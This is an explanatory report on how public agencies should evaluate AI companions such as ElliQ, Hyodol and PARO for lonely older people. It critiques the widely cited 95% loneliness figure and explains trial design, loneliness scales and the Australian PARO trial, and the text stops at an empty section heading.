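# What Evidence Public Agencies Should Require Before Giving AI Companions to Vulnerable Older People

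## What are public agencies deploying, and on what evidence?

An AI companion is a device or program, with or without a robot body, that keeps a person company by conversing through voice or text. Public agencies have become important buyers. A district of Seoul began testing a talking doll with residents in 2019, and in 2022 New York State announced it would give a tabletop robot, ElliQ, to hundreds of older people. Florida, Michigan and Washington State also provide ElliQ to some residents, according to The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024), a syndicated New York Times article. The agencies hope to relieve loneliness, which researchers have linked to depression, dementia, heart disease and earlier death.

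ElliQ, made by the Israeli start-up Intuition Robotics, is a fair example of what such a device does in a home. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) describes a lamp-like unit with a touch screen alongside, which swivels towards the user and lights up as it talks. A camera and microphone detect when someone is near, and an algorithm chooses when to speak and what to suggest, based on the person's habits, preferences, apparent mood and the time of day. Unlike a smart speaker, which mostly waits for a command, ElliQ starts conversations. It may ask how someone slept, remind them about a pill, propose a quiz or a breathing exercise, or set up a video call with a relative. Fry (2023), in *She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years*, recounts how Dorothy Elicati, an 84-year-old widow living alone north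 of New York City, fell in her TV room. The device detected her calling out and phoned a neighbour and then her daughter. Some users found the unprompted remarks annoying.

Agencies tend to discuss loneliness and social isolation together, but they are different conditions. Loneliness is the distress people feel when their relationships fall short of what they want. Social isolation, as FOX 5 NY's *How robots help older New Yorkers fight social isolation* defines it, is a lack of social contact, with few or no people to interact with regularly. A device can improve one and worsen the other. Martha Lipham, who lives in a senior complex in Elmira, New York, enjoys the bingo nights there but likes the robot ElliQ more than she likes the other players. WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* describes an evening when she skipped bingo to talk to it. She might well score better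 on a loneliness questionnaire while having fewer conversations with people.

### New York's ElliQ programme

The New York State Office for the Aging, which runs the programme, planned at the launch in May 2022 to place ElliQ with 800 older adults, according to MedCity News' *How an AI robot can help seniors battle loneliness* (2022). Fry later gave the target as 834. County offices choose the recipients. Case managers ask about loneliness as part of an assessment, family caregivers give a view on the match, and the screening excludes people with Alzheimer's disease or other dementia. The agency's average client is an 83-year-old woman on a low income with four to ten chronic conditions.

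Counts of the devices in homes differ. Fry found that a little over 300 people had one by September 2023. In mid-2024, Dor Skuler, the chief executive of Intuition Robotics, put the number at roughly 900. Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that the state had placed about 750 of the roughly 900 devices it had acquired. Perhaps Skuler was counting devices supplied, while the AP was counting devices in homes.

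WAMC reported a cost of $1.4 million over the two-year rollout. This is consistent with the roughly $700,000 a year that The Star reported in 2024, by which time the programme had become a regular line in the state budget. For 834 devices, the total works out at about $1,680 each over two years, or $70 a month. A private customer in 2024 would have paid between $1,450 and $1,690 for the same period. The state therefore seems to be paying roughly the retail price, and the county case managers' time is presumably an additional cost.

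Greg Olsen, the agency's director, has publicly cited a 95% reduction in loneliness, heavy use of the robot (33.6 interactions per person per day in one count, 37 in another), and the enthusiasm of clients and case managers. He has also called ElliQ cost-effective, comparing its price with the nearly $7 billion a year that social isolation costs Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. That comparison only works if the robot reduces isolation, or at least the illness that goes with it. Interaction counts cannot show this, because a very lonely person may talk to the device all day and remain very lonely. The agency's case therefore depends mainly on the 95% figure.

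### South Korea's companion dolls

South Korea has a much larger deployment of a soft doll called Hyodol, which acts like a grandchild. It greets its owner at the door, sings, gives reminders about meals and medication, and says it loves them. The company, also named Hyodol, counts around 14,500 in use in South Korea, including privately owned dolls and dolls in nursing homes as well as those that governments rent out, according to Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026), an AFP report. That is more than fifteen times the size of the New York programme. Part of the doll's conversation comes from ChatGPT, a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that generates open-ended talk. The rest follows scripts that the company's head, Kim Ji-hee, wrote after interviewing older people. One greeting is "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day." If the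 user has consented, the company passes recordings about sleep, mood, meals and pain to the user's welfare worker.

*‘말벗 AI’에 의존하는 노인들… “챗봇 넘어 진짜 돌봄 로봇 필요”* (구, 2026), an article in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, reports that 124 local governments across the country use a second doll, the plush Chorongi, which the Mapo district of Seoul first piloted in 2019. This figure is separate from the 14,500 given for Hyodol. Districts of Seoul and the city of Yongin also hand out other AI care devices, some of them intended to detect signs of a "lonely death", the Korean term for dying alone and going undiscovered for a long time.

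The Korean case for these devices, as AFP describes it, is based mainly on need. The country recorded more than 3,920 lonely deaths in 2024, the most since records began in 2017, and about 42% of households consist of one person. These figures explain why a mayor would want to act, but there is little data on whether a doll helps. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* summarises one study of Hyodol users in which loneliness and depression fell in some groups, but the declines were small enough to be due to chance. Other talking robots have had a few small trials, with mixed results.

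### Where the 95% comes from

New York's 95% figure is the most widely repeated number in this field, and its meaning has changed as people have repeated it. Olsen told WAMC that the programme had brought a 95% reduction in loneliness. Small (2026), in *‘She Makes Me Laugh’*, likewise credits ElliQ with "reducing loneliness by 95%". But Olsen told Fry that 95% of users *reported* a reduction. According to the state's report, as quoted in The Star, 95% of users called the robot "helpful in reducing loneliness and improving well-being". In Intuition Robotics' *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers* (2024), the company asks what exactly the 95% means but answers with usage counts (over 30 interactions a day, six times a week, three quarters of them related to well-being) and no loneliness score.

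These claims mean very different things. Suppose 107 people each score 50 on a loneliness scale, and a few months later 102 of them score 49 while the other five still score 50. Then 95% of the group have become less lonely, but the group's average score has fallen by about 2%. And 95% of people could call a robot helpful without anyone's score changing.

I chose 107 because the state's sample was 107 older adults who had kept ElliQ for at least 30 days, according to Broadbent and colleagues, who report the state's result. More than 300 New Yorkers had the robot by that September, some too recently to qualify, so the 95% may describe about a third of recipients.

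The company's own survey is better documented, and its respondents overlap with the state's. Broadbent and colleagues report that 173 of the 278 users (62%) who received a seven-item questionnaire, the CoBot-I-7, completed it. They came from 15 programmes in the United States and Canada, and ElliQ itself asked the questions after at least 30 days in the home. Of those who answered, 80% agreed or strongly agreed that the robot's company made them feel less lonely, 74% rated their quality of life as better or very much better since getting it, and 56% agreed that it helped them connect to other people. On loneliness, respondents judged the robot's effect on them rather than reporting how lonely they were, and the paper gives no loneliness scores from before the robot arrived and no comparison group.

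*The Results Are In* (Andruszkiewicz, 2023), a post on the company's blog, reports that ElliQ "reduced loneliness for 95.9% of respondents" in what appears to be the same survey. Neither account explains the gap between 80% and 95.9%. The higher figure probably also counts the mildest favourable answer. The quality-of-life figure rises in the same way, from 74% to 90%, when "somewhat better" is included.

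Responders had more active days with the robot than non-responders, and anyone who gave it up within the first month was not surveyed. Broadbent and colleagues do not report how many people did so. If all 105 non-responders would have disagreed with the loneliness item, the share feeling less lonely would drop from 80% to about 50% of those asked. Even in that worst case, this is a respectable result for a new gadget among people of this age.

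Elizabeth Broadbent, the study's lead author and a health psychologist at the University of Auckland, told Demaitre (2024), in *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship*, that the maker ran most of the study. Skuler is a co-author of the paper, and three of the other authors developed the questionnaire, as Duke Today's *Could AI-Powered Robot Companions Combat Human Loneliness?* (2023) discloses. None of this is improper, and the paper is open about its limits, but no independent party has checked the numbers that New York relies on. Intuition Robotics also announced in January 2024 that it had built generative AI into ElliQ, so the 2023 surveys describe an earlier version of the product.

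The peer-reviewed paper does not support a 95% reduction in loneliness. It repeats the state's figure without testing it, and its own data support the narrower claim that most people who kept the robot and answered the survey liked having it and felt less alone in its company. It calls for randomised trials. In October 2026, the Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here*, a notice recruiting for an eight-week home study of ElliQ in Texas, still cited the company's 95% figure as "demonstrating its effectiveness".

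### Why measuring before and after is not enough

New York could cheaply collect better evidence. According to WAMC, county screeners already ask applicants questions such as "How often do you feel that no one really knows you well?" The state could repeat those questions six months later. This would be a pre-post study, which measures the same people before and after a service with no comparison group. It would be better than a single survey because it would measure changes in loneliness rather than opinions about the robot, but it could not show that the robot caused those changes.

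The biggest problem is regression to the mean. A loneliness score reflects both how lonely a person generally is and temporary circumstances, such as a cold or a friend being away. Many people who score high are having an unusually bad week, which has usually passed by the time they are measured again. An agency that enrols people because they score high will therefore see their average score improve even if what it gives them has no effect.

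The size of this improvement follows from two numbers. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. The test-retest correlation measures how closely people's scores on two occasions agree, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). Take a scale with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and suppose the correlation is 0.7. For a person who scores 50, one standard deviation above average, the expected second score is

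40 + 0.7 × (50 − 40) = 47.

People who score exactly 50 improve by 3 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, with no service. If an agency admits everyone who scores 50 or more, the expected improvement without any service is larger. On a bell-shaped scale those people average about 55, and they would be expected to improve by about 4.6 points, or 0.46 standard deviations. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium, so an evaluator could publish a near-medium effect for a device that does nothing.

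The drift in this example would be smaller if an agency recruited among clients who are lonelier than the public, because people drift back towards the average of the group they come from, and that group's average is higher. With a correlation of 0.9, the person at 50 would improve by only 1 point. But many people reach an agency at a low point, which makes the problem worse. Elicati lost her husband of 65 years in November 2022 and got her robot about six months later. She doubts that she could have got through those months without it, and she may be right. But grief often eases in the first year or two, and in a before-and-after comparison all of that easing would look like the robot's effect.

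Drop-out can also make recipients appear to improve. For example, if 50 of 100 recipients get 4 points better and 50 get 4 points worse, for reasons unrelated to the device, the true average change is zero. But if only 40 of those who improved and 20 of those who got worse remain at follow-up, those 60 show an average gain of 1.3 points.

Politeness may also have influenced the answers. The robot comes free from an agency the person may depend on for other help, and in the ElliQ survey the robot itself asked the questions. Monica Perez, an early user in Beacon, New York, said in a story carried by The Star that she almost loves ElliQ "like a person". People who feel that way probably won't answer bluntly when the device asks how useful it is.

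Novelty matters less for the company's survey, whose respondents had been registered with ElliQ for more than nine months on average, than for the state's sample, where the stated minimum was 30 days. Events outside the programme can also change scores. Someone who enrols in January and answers again in June may respond differently because of the season, and the first New York robots went out while senior centres and families were still recovering from the pandemic.

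### What a randomised trial adds

A randomised controlled trial deals with most of this by assigning people at random either to receive the service or to join a control group that does not. Apart from random differences, the two groups start out alike, with similar bad weeks behind them and the same spring ahead, so the difference between them at the end is an estimate of the service's effect. Some writers have used "randomised" loosely about ElliQ, though picking users at random to survey differs from deciding at random who gets a robot. Andruszkiewicz wrote of a "randomized group of users", and Demaitre of "randomized controls", but the published paper describes no control group.

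Suppose both groups in the example start at 50. After six months the control group averages 47 and the group with the device 45. A pre-post study of the device group alone would report a 5-point improvement. The trial shows that 3 of those points would have come without the device, which accounts for the other 2. Dividing those 2 points by the standard deviation of 10 gives an effect size of 0.2, which is small but might still be worth $70 a month.

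One trial gives only an estimate of the true effect. The confidence interval, conventionally set at 95% (unrelated to New York's 95% figure), is the range of true effects compatible with the data. With 100 people in each group, the interval around a 2-point difference runs from about −0.8 to 4.8, so the device might be quite useful, do nothing, or do slight harm. With 417 in each group, it runs from about 0.6 to 3.4, which excludes zero.

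New York planned to hand out 834 robots, enough for a trial with two groups of 417. The state could have run that trial without buying more devices or denying anyone a robot, by drawing lots for who got one first and measuring everyone's loneliness before the second group received theirs. By Fry's count, more than 500 of the robots had still not reached anyone sixteen months after the announcement, so most recipients were waiting anyway.

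Veeva's *Effects of a proactive social robot for older adults in reducing loneliness* describes a registered randomised trial of ElliQ among older adults living alone, with a waiting-list control group, at two care organisations, Baycrest and the Jewish Senior Living Group. Broadbent and colleagues cite no results from it. A waiting list accounts for regression to the mean and seasonal changes, but not for politeness or novelty, because only one group has a new device and someone to thank for it. An active control group, which also receives something, such as a tablet or a weekly phone call, would address this. Broadbent recommended this approach to Demaitre, saying the next step for ElliQ should be a trial with "half with ElliQ and half with something else".

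## What should count as success?

A trial shows a device's effect only on the outcomes its designers chose to measure. An agency that buys AI companions to relieve loneliness should use a score on an established loneliness scale as its main outcome. It also needs measures of human contact, health and quality of life.

### What the loneliness scales measure

Researchers most often use the UCLA Loneliness Scale to measure loneliness. People answer 20 questions, such as "How often do you feel left out?", from "never" (one point) to "always" (four points). The scoring is reversed for the nine positive questions, such as "How often do you feel close to people?". Totals run from 20 to 80, and a higher total means more loneliness. New York's county screeners already ask applicants at least one of the 20 questions. Researchers have not agreed on a cutoff score for loneliness.

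Large surveys often measure loneliness with three questions, about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated, which give a total score from 3 to 9. According to *Clinical relevance of loneliness in the treatment of depression*, the most common cutoffs for loneliness are scores above 4 and above 6, so someone who scores 5 or 6 counts as lonely in some studies and not in others.

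Researchers in the Netherlands developed the De Jong Gierveld Loneliness Scale for older adults. People respond "yes", "more or less" or "no" to 11 statements. Six are negative and concern emotional loneliness ("I miss having a really close friend"), and five are positive and concern social loneliness ("There are many people I can trust completely"). Each answer that suggests loneliness scores one point, and "more or less" always counts as lonely. Totals run from 0 to 11, with 3 or more classed as lonely and 9 or more as severely lonely. This scoring can hide progress. If a man answers "yes" to all six negative statements in January and "more or less" to all six in July, his score on them stays the same even though he feels better.

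The UK government's *Research on the measurement of loneliness* (2025) found 50 studies that tracked people's loneliness during a programme. Of these, 21 used the UCLA scale, 11 its three-question version and 12 the De Jong Gierveld scale. The researchers found no evidence on which scale detects change best. The experts they consulted thought longer scales detect change better, but that long questionnaires tire people and are poorly suited to those with cognitive impairment. An agency could use either long scale as its main outcome measure. The three-question version is probably too coarse, because a person's score can change by at most six points.

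The loneliness scales were not designed for people who talk to devices. One De Jong Gierveld statement reads "There is always someone I can talk to about my day-to-day problems". A woman who talks to ElliQ every morning might answer "yes" with the robot in mind, and her score would improve although nothing had changed between her and other people. Some would say that this is the relief the agency paid for, and they may be right. The agency should still know whether the improvement came from the robot or from other people, and interviewers could ask her afterwards whom she was thinking of.

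Small differences in procedure can also change loneliness scores or make them harder to compare. *Barriers to identifying and comparing rates of adaptive and maladaptive loneliness* notes that the UCLA instructions set no timeframe, so people may describe how they feel in general. Adding "in the past month" would help. In a Dutch comparison from 1992, the average De Jong Gierveld score was 3.4 on postal questionnaires and 2.6 in face-to-face interviews, so an agency that interviews people at the start and posts a form later could miss a real improvement. Yan, Johnson and Jones (2024), in *The Impact of Interaction Time and Verbal Engagement with Personal Voice Assistants*, used eight UCLA questions but divided the total by 20, the number of questions in the full scale. This does not affect whether a change is significant, but the scores must be converted before they can be compared with those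 from other studies.

### How much change matters

A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one as large. With enough participants, even a tiny difference can be significant. In *Behavioral Activation and Mindfulness Interventions in Reducing Loneliness and Improving Well-Being*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) randomised 1,151 lonely people in Hong Kong, all aged 65 or over, poor and living alone, to one of three kinds of phone calls from older volunteers over four weeks. One group received behavioural activation (planning and doing rewarding activities), another learned mindfulness, and a control group had friendly chats.

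At 12 months the behavioural activation group scored 0.73 points lower than the control group on the 20-item UCLA scale, with a confidence interval from 0.16 to 1.29. The interval excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant. But changing one answer from "sometimes" to "rarely" moves a person's score by a whole point, so the average gain was less than one step on one question. The researchers had decided in advance that 2.86 points was the smallest clinically important improvement, and even the top of the interval is less than half of that.

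Averages can hide a benefit to a minority, though. If a quarter of the group had gained an extra 2.86 points and the rest had gained nothing extra, the average difference would also have been about 0.7. Comparing the share of people in each group who improved by at least 2.86 points would check for this. Tang and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.35 and 0.43 among participants who reached the threshold. I would put little weight on these, because selecting people by how well they did undoes the random assignment.

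Where do such thresholds come from? Many come from measurement error. The usual formula for a "reliable" change in one person's score is

1.96 × √2 × standard deviation × √(1 − reliability),

where reliability runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). *Predictors and moderators of outcome of ICBT for loneliness*, an analysis of an online therapy trial, arrived at 2.73 to 2.92 points on a nine-question UCLA scale in this way. *A Digital App-Based Intervention (Platoniq) to Reduce Loneliness* shows what a difference the threshold makes. Its 67 respondents improved by 2.2 points on average after four weeks, with an effect size of 0.71, but only 30 of them (45%) improved by the 3 points that the researchers treated as meaningful. A reliable change is one that noise probably did not cause, which is different from one that the person cares about.

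Experts can also agree on how large a change counts as success. In *Comparative effectiveness of nature-based social prescribing to alleviate loneliness in Spain*, Papon, Jahn and colleagues (2026) used data from a Barcelona trial that referred lonely adults to group activities in nature. By expert consensus, they counted a fall of two or more points on the 11-item De Jong Gierveld loneliness scale as success, and a later rise of two or more as relapse. They preferred this to the cut-off of 3 because someone who drops from 9 to 6 has improved but still counts as lonely.

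Cut-offs can make small changes look large. In *Combating Loneliness in Older Adults during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of a Greek volunteer programme, the average UCLA loneliness score fell by only 0.85 points, but the share of people classed as "not lonely" rose from 14.6% to 27.9%. Many of the people who moved into that category must have started close to the cut-off.

A two-point rule still needs a control group, because some people will meet it without a programme. In the Barcelona comparison group, who received information about local activities but no organised programme, about 19% met it within three months. *Evaluation of a Virtual Tai Chi Program for Older Veterans* reports that severely lonely participants improved by 1.58 points on the De Jong Gierveld scale and moderately lonely ones by 1.13, while those who were not lonely got worse by 0.65. Regression to the mean would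 produce this pattern even if tai chi had no effect.

The best threshold would come from older people themselves. *Estimating the Smallest Worthwhile Difference of Participation in Community Gathering Places* (2026) looks for the smallest effect that would motivate residents to take part in community activities. An agency could similarly ask prospective recipients how much less lonely they would need to feel to accept a camera and microphone in the living room. Until someone does this, two points on the De Jong Gierveld scale is a reasonable provisional standard, provided the agency sets it before seeing any results. A cheap and harmless device might justify a lower one.

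### Outcomes other than loneliness

The table lists questionnaires that would cover most of what else an agency needs to know.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human contact | Lubben Social Network Scale, 6 questions | Relatives and friends the person hears from at least monthly, can confide in or can ask for help | 0 to 30, higher is better |
| Depression | Geriatric Depression Scale, 15 yes-or-no questions | Mood over the past week | 0 to 15, lower is better |
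| Health-related quality of life | EQ-5D, 5 questions | Mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, anxiety or depression | 1 is full health, 0 is equivalent to death |
| Capability | ICECAP-O, 5 questions | Love and friendship, security, feeling valued, enjoyment, independence | 0 to 1, higher is better |
| Social-care quality of life | ASCOT, 8 areas of life | Food, cleanliness, safety, home, social contact, occupation, control, dignity | 1 is the ideal |
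| Carer burden | Zarit Burden Interview, 22 questions | Strain on the carer's health, money and social life | 0 to 88, lower is better |

**Human contact** is the most neglected of these. CCSMH's *Summary of Screening Tools* (2025), from a Canadian coalition on older people's mental health, lists isolation scales such as the Lubben alongside those for loneliness. But none of the 17 studies reviewed in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) used a validated measure of isolation. A loneliness score alone would miss a result like that of *Building Digital Literacy in Older Adults of Low Socioeconomic Status in Singapore*, where Lubben scores fell by 1.26 points among people in the programme and rose by 0.20 in the comparison group. Lower scores mean more isolation. The difference could be due to chance,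 but the confidence interval runs from 3.4 points worse than the comparison group to 0.5 points better. A loss of 3 points would be serious for people like those in the Hong Kong trial, who averaged about 8 out of 30 at the start.

The Lubben scale can miss a drop in contact. If a daughter goes from phoning every day to phoning once a week, her mother still hears from her at least monthly, so the score does not change. An agency should also ask each person to keep a diary for one week at every measurement point, recording the number and length of visits and calls and who made them. Video calls that the device sets up count as human contact, but conversations with the device do not.

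Depression overlaps with loneliness, but a companion might relieve one without the other. In the seven studies with usable data in the review by Satake and colleagues, scores on the 15-question Geriatric Depression Scale improved by an average of 1.3 points. The smallest change detectable in one person with 67% confidence is about 1.95 points, so measurement error would produce a shift that large in roughly a third of people whose mood has not changed. The average improvement may be real, but it is modest, and researchers have not agreed on how large a change matters to patients.

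**Quality of life** lets an agency compare a companion with other things it could buy. Economists convert EQ-5D answers into a value and multiply it by time to get quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. In the Barcelona data, people averaged 0.69 while lonely and 0.76 once their loneliness score had fallen by two points or more. If New York's robot, at about $840 a year, moves one extra recipient in ten from the first state to the second, the gain is 0.007 QALYs per robot per year, at a cost of roughly $117,000 per QALY. If it moves three in ten, the cost is about $39,000 per QALY. This rough calculation leaves out case managers' time, and it probably overstates the robot's value because some people become less lonely as a result of better health.

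None of the EQ-5D questions is about company, and Papon and colleagues warn that QALYs may miss changes in loneliness. ICECAP-O and ASCOT are better here, and ASCOT's question refers to contact with *people*, so respondents are less likely to answer with a robot in mind. *From digital companionship to capability building* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators of conversational AI have relied too much on short-term mood and satisfaction and should ask what older people become able to do. The paper is conceptual and offers no data, but it usefully draws attention to control and independence. Still, a programme should not be judged a failure because an 83-year-old wants company from the device and has no interest in learning anything from it.

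Data on **use of services** should come from records, because people forget appointments. The data should cover doctor's visits, emergency visits, hospital nights, home-care hours and moves into residential care. Olsen's comparison of ElliQ's price with Medicare's costs depends on these figures. More visits are not always bad, since a device may prompt someone to see a doctor about chest pain.

A companion may reduce **carer burden** by giving a daughter an evening off, or increase it by giving her another device to maintain. Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues (2027), in *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*, saw both effects among people with mild cognitive impairment and their care partners. Partners felt relief once a smart speaker did what they wanted, but they often set it up and operated it themselves.

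### Why use and satisfaction are not benefits

Zubatiy and her colleagues, like many agencies, began by counting interactions. They put Google smart speakers in the homes of 26 pairs, each a person with mild cognitive impairment and a care partner, for ten weeks at a time, and logged 9,328 interactions. Some of the heaviest users were unhappy. Their counts were high because they kept repeating requests the speaker had failed to carry out, and each failure counted as another interaction.

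The researchers then gave seven pairs a medication reminder for 20 weeks. About 38% of user interactions came from breakdowns, in which people repeated themselves, rephrased or asked why the reminder had come. One typical reply was "Are you sure I have not taken it". If the same share applied to the 33.6 daily interactions that New York reports for ElliQ, about 13 would come from breakdowns. ElliQ is a different kind of device and its share may be much lower, but an agency cannot tell from the total alone.

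LLMs reduce these breakdowns but make counting harder in another way. The team is now testing Robin, an LLM-based companion that checks in twice a day on older people in an assisted living community. A resident may listen to the day's activities, get all she needs and say nothing, or she may be in the shower and miss the check-in. The log records no user interaction in either case. Long conversations are just as ambiguous. A person may talk for an hour because she enjoys it or because nobody has called that week.

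Zubatiy and colleagues conclude that researchers should give users' accounts more weight than quantitative measures, noting that participants described relief, companionship, trust and independence. Interviews reveal problems that a questionnaire would miss. But politeness can distort both interviews and surveys, and the UK government's experts warned that people may give answers that please the provider. Zubatiy and colleagues once saw people treating the speaker as a living being as a sign that it had fitted into their lives. Such attachment shows engagement, but it can occur whether a person's life has improved or narrowed.

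Agencies should still collect use and satisfaction data, because they help explain a trial's result. When a trial finds no change in loneliness, the problem is uptake if most of the devices sit unplugged. If people use them daily, the devices probably don't reduce loneliness.

### When a person cannot fill in a questionnaire

Some people with dementia can answer simple questions about how they feel, particularly with plain wording or pictures, so interviewers should ask them first. When that fails, a relative or care worker can complete a proxy version of EQ-5D, but proxies often rate quality of life lower than the person would. Proxies' own feelings also affect their answers, so a son who is sleeping better may rate his mother as happier. Loneliness is especially hard to rate by proxy, because a care worker can see that a man eats alone but not how much company he wants.

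Researchers therefore often measure behaviour. With the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory, a care worker rates how often each of 29 behaviours, including pacing, shouting, hitting and repeating questions, occurred in the past two weeks, from 1 (never) to 7 (several times an hour). Totals run from 29 to 203. The ratings depend on memory, and small shifts in judgement can add up. If a care worker recalls five behaviours as happening "less than once a week" when she would earlier have said "once or twice a week", the total falls by five points without any change in the resident.

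Raters who know who received the device are likely to make such shifts in one direction. Staff who asked for the robot may remember a calmer fortnight, and staff who resent it may remember a worse one. The remedy is to use raters who do not know who has the device, but this is difficult when it sits on the bedside table. None of the 17 studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed had blinded outcome assessment. Some blinding is feasible when people can answer for themselves. In the Hong Kong trial, participants knew what calls they were getting, but the research assistants who interviewed them did not, and neither the participants nor the volunteers knew the study's hypotheses.

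Coded video relies less on memory than staff ratings do. Researchers film short periods, and trained coders mark for each interval whether the person smiles, speaks, looks around or shows distress. Two coders should rate some of the same clips to check that they agree. Filming people while they hold a robot mostly captures their reaction to the robot, and the coders can see who has one. Filming both groups at a meal, with the device out of the room, solves both problems and shows whether any benefit lasts beyond the session. The result can depend on the method. In a large Australian trial of the robotic seal PARO, video showed less agitation with PARO than with usual care, but staff ratings did not.

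### When to measure

An agency should measure its main outcome at six and twelve months. The interventions in the studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed ranged from three brief sessions to four months, so they provide little evidence about a device that stays in someone's home for years. By six months, most of the novelty should have worn off. The twelve-month measurement falls in the same season as the first, and by then slower outcomes such as hospital use and lost friendships have had time to appear.

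People drop out during long follow-up. In the Hong Kong trial, 60.7% had left by twelve months, including 70% of the mindfulness group but only 50% of the control group. When groups shrink this unevenly, the people who remain may no longer be comparable. It is therefore safer to measure the main result at six months and check at twelve months whether it lasts.

The agency should also measure people again after the device has gone, perhaps one month and three months later. If loneliness returns, that does not prove the device failed, any more than poor hearing without a hearing aid proves the aid failed. But devices break, budgets end and people move into care homes, and an agency needs to know what happens to them then. The worst outcome would be that a person ends up lonelier than before the device came, because friends stopped calling while the person had it and did not start again. The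 agency could detect this only by using both the contact diary and a measurement after removal. It can do so without taking devices away from contented people, by following those who return the device or lose it for other reasons, though people who give it up by choice probably liked it less. A trial that lends the device for a fixed period gives a better comparison, provided the researchers tell participants at the start when the loan will end.

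## What have trials of care robots found?

Care robots have a longer record of controlled trials than talking companions do, mostly with care home residents who have dementia. PARO dominates this evidence, according to *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, an overview of 16 systematic reviews. PARO is a furry robotic baby seal, developed in Japan as a substitute for visiting animals. It weighs about 2.5 kg and reacts to stroking and voices by blinking, moving its head and flippers, and making seal pup sounds. It does not talk, so agencies cannot apply the results directly to ElliQ or Hyodol. But the largest PARO trial included a comparison that buyers of any companion should look for.

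### The Australian PARO trial

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of 415 residents with dementia from 28 care homes around Brisbane. The residents were about 85 on average, three quarters were women, and most were severely impaired. The researchers randomised whole homes, because residents of one home might otherwise have shared the seals. Nine homes received the robotic seal, PARO, ten received the same seal with its robotics switched off, and nine continued with usual care.

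In the robot and toy groups, a research assistant brought the seal three afternoons a week for ten weeks, asking for the resident's verbal assent each time. The assistant read out a short script, left the resident alone with the seal and collected it 15 minutes later. In earlier PARO studies a person had encouraged the interaction, so researchers could not separate the robot's effect from that person's. In this trial the two groups had the same visits and equally soft, heavy seals that differed only in their electronics.

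To measure outcomes, the researchers filmed each resident for the 15 minutes before a session and the 15 minutes during it. Trained coders timed signs of agitation, emotion and engagement, and the score was the change from the first period to the second. Care staff also completed a 14-behaviour short form of the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory, scored from 14 to 70.

The table gives the differences between groups at week 10, with 95% confidence intervals. A positive number favours the first-named group. The usual-care group had no seal to look at or talk to, so those cells are empty.

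| Outcome at week 10 | Robot vs usual care | Toy vs usual care | Robot vs toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less agitation, on video | 6.1 (1.4 to 10.7) | 4.8 (−0.3 to 9.9) | 1.2 (−4.0 to 6.5) |
| Less agitation, rated by staff | 3.9 (−0.5 to 8.3) | 2.7 (−2.5 to 7.9) | 1.2 (−3.8 to 6.2) |
| More pleasure, on video | 2.2 (0.5 to 3.9) | 1.0 (−0.4 to 2.4) | 1.2 (−0.7 to 3.1) |
| Less time with a neutral expression | 4.1 (−0.5 to 8.7) | 3.5 (−1.6 to 8.7) | 0.6 (−3.4 to 4.6) |
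| More looking at the seal | | | 12.3 (9.1 to 15.5) |
| More talking to the seal | | | 3.6 (1.3 to 5.9) |

The robot seal held people's attention better than the toy did. In the main analysis, the effect size was 0.61 for looking at the seal and 0.29 for talking to it. The trial found no reliable difference between the robot and the toy in agitation or mood.

Moyle and colleagues report an effect size of 0.12 for the robot against usual care on agitation measured from video, which probably understates the difference at week 10. Their main figure, a difference of 3.3 points, matches the average of the differences at week 10 (6.1 points) and at baseline (0.6 points), before anyone had a seal. At week 10 alone, the effect size was 0.31. Using only week 10 raises the toy's difference from usual care by about as much as the robot's, from 2.1 to 4.8 points.

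The staff ratings showed no significant difference between any of the groups, but they are weak evidence that PARO failed. Staff provided usable ratings for only 209 of the 415 residents, and many forms were missing at week 10. The researchers filled gaps with each resident's last recorded score, which tends to hide change. The confidence interval for PARO against usual care also includes a gain of 8 points. Both measures could also be right. Residents had PARO for 45 minutes a week, while staff rated a whole fortnight. If the seal calms people only while they hold it, the staff ratings would barely change.

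A smaller Australian trial also had mixed results. *The use of technology by seniors with neurocognitive disorders in long-term care*, a scoping review, describes this trial of 43 residents with dementia and chronic pain. Observers saw less pain behaviour in those who used PARO, and their use of as-needed medication fell, but staff ratings of pain, agitation, anxiety and depression did not differ significantly.

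### How the effects faded

In the large trial, PARO's effect on residents' pleasure, compared with usual care, shrank from 0.78 in week 1 to 0.60 in week 5 and 0.35 in week 10. The advantage had gone five weeks after the sessions ended. Compared with the toy, PARO gave significantly more pleasure only in the first week. Residents continued to look at PARO more than at the toy after the difference in pleasure was no longer significant, with effect sizes for looking of 0.59, 0.60 and 0.68 in the same three weeks.

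The videos also showed more anger with the robot than with usual care in weeks 1 and 5, and more than with the toy in week 5. Moyle and colleagues traced this to a small group of residents. Some were angry because PARO interrupted what they were doing, some because other residents kept handling it, and some because the assistant took it away.

*Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, another scoping review, summarises a follow-up analysis in which residents with less agitation and milder impairment gained more from PARO. The researchers recommended reserving PARO for people with low to moderate agitation. This is awkward for care homes, because the residents whose agitation causes the most trouble seem to benefit least.

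### Why the toy matters

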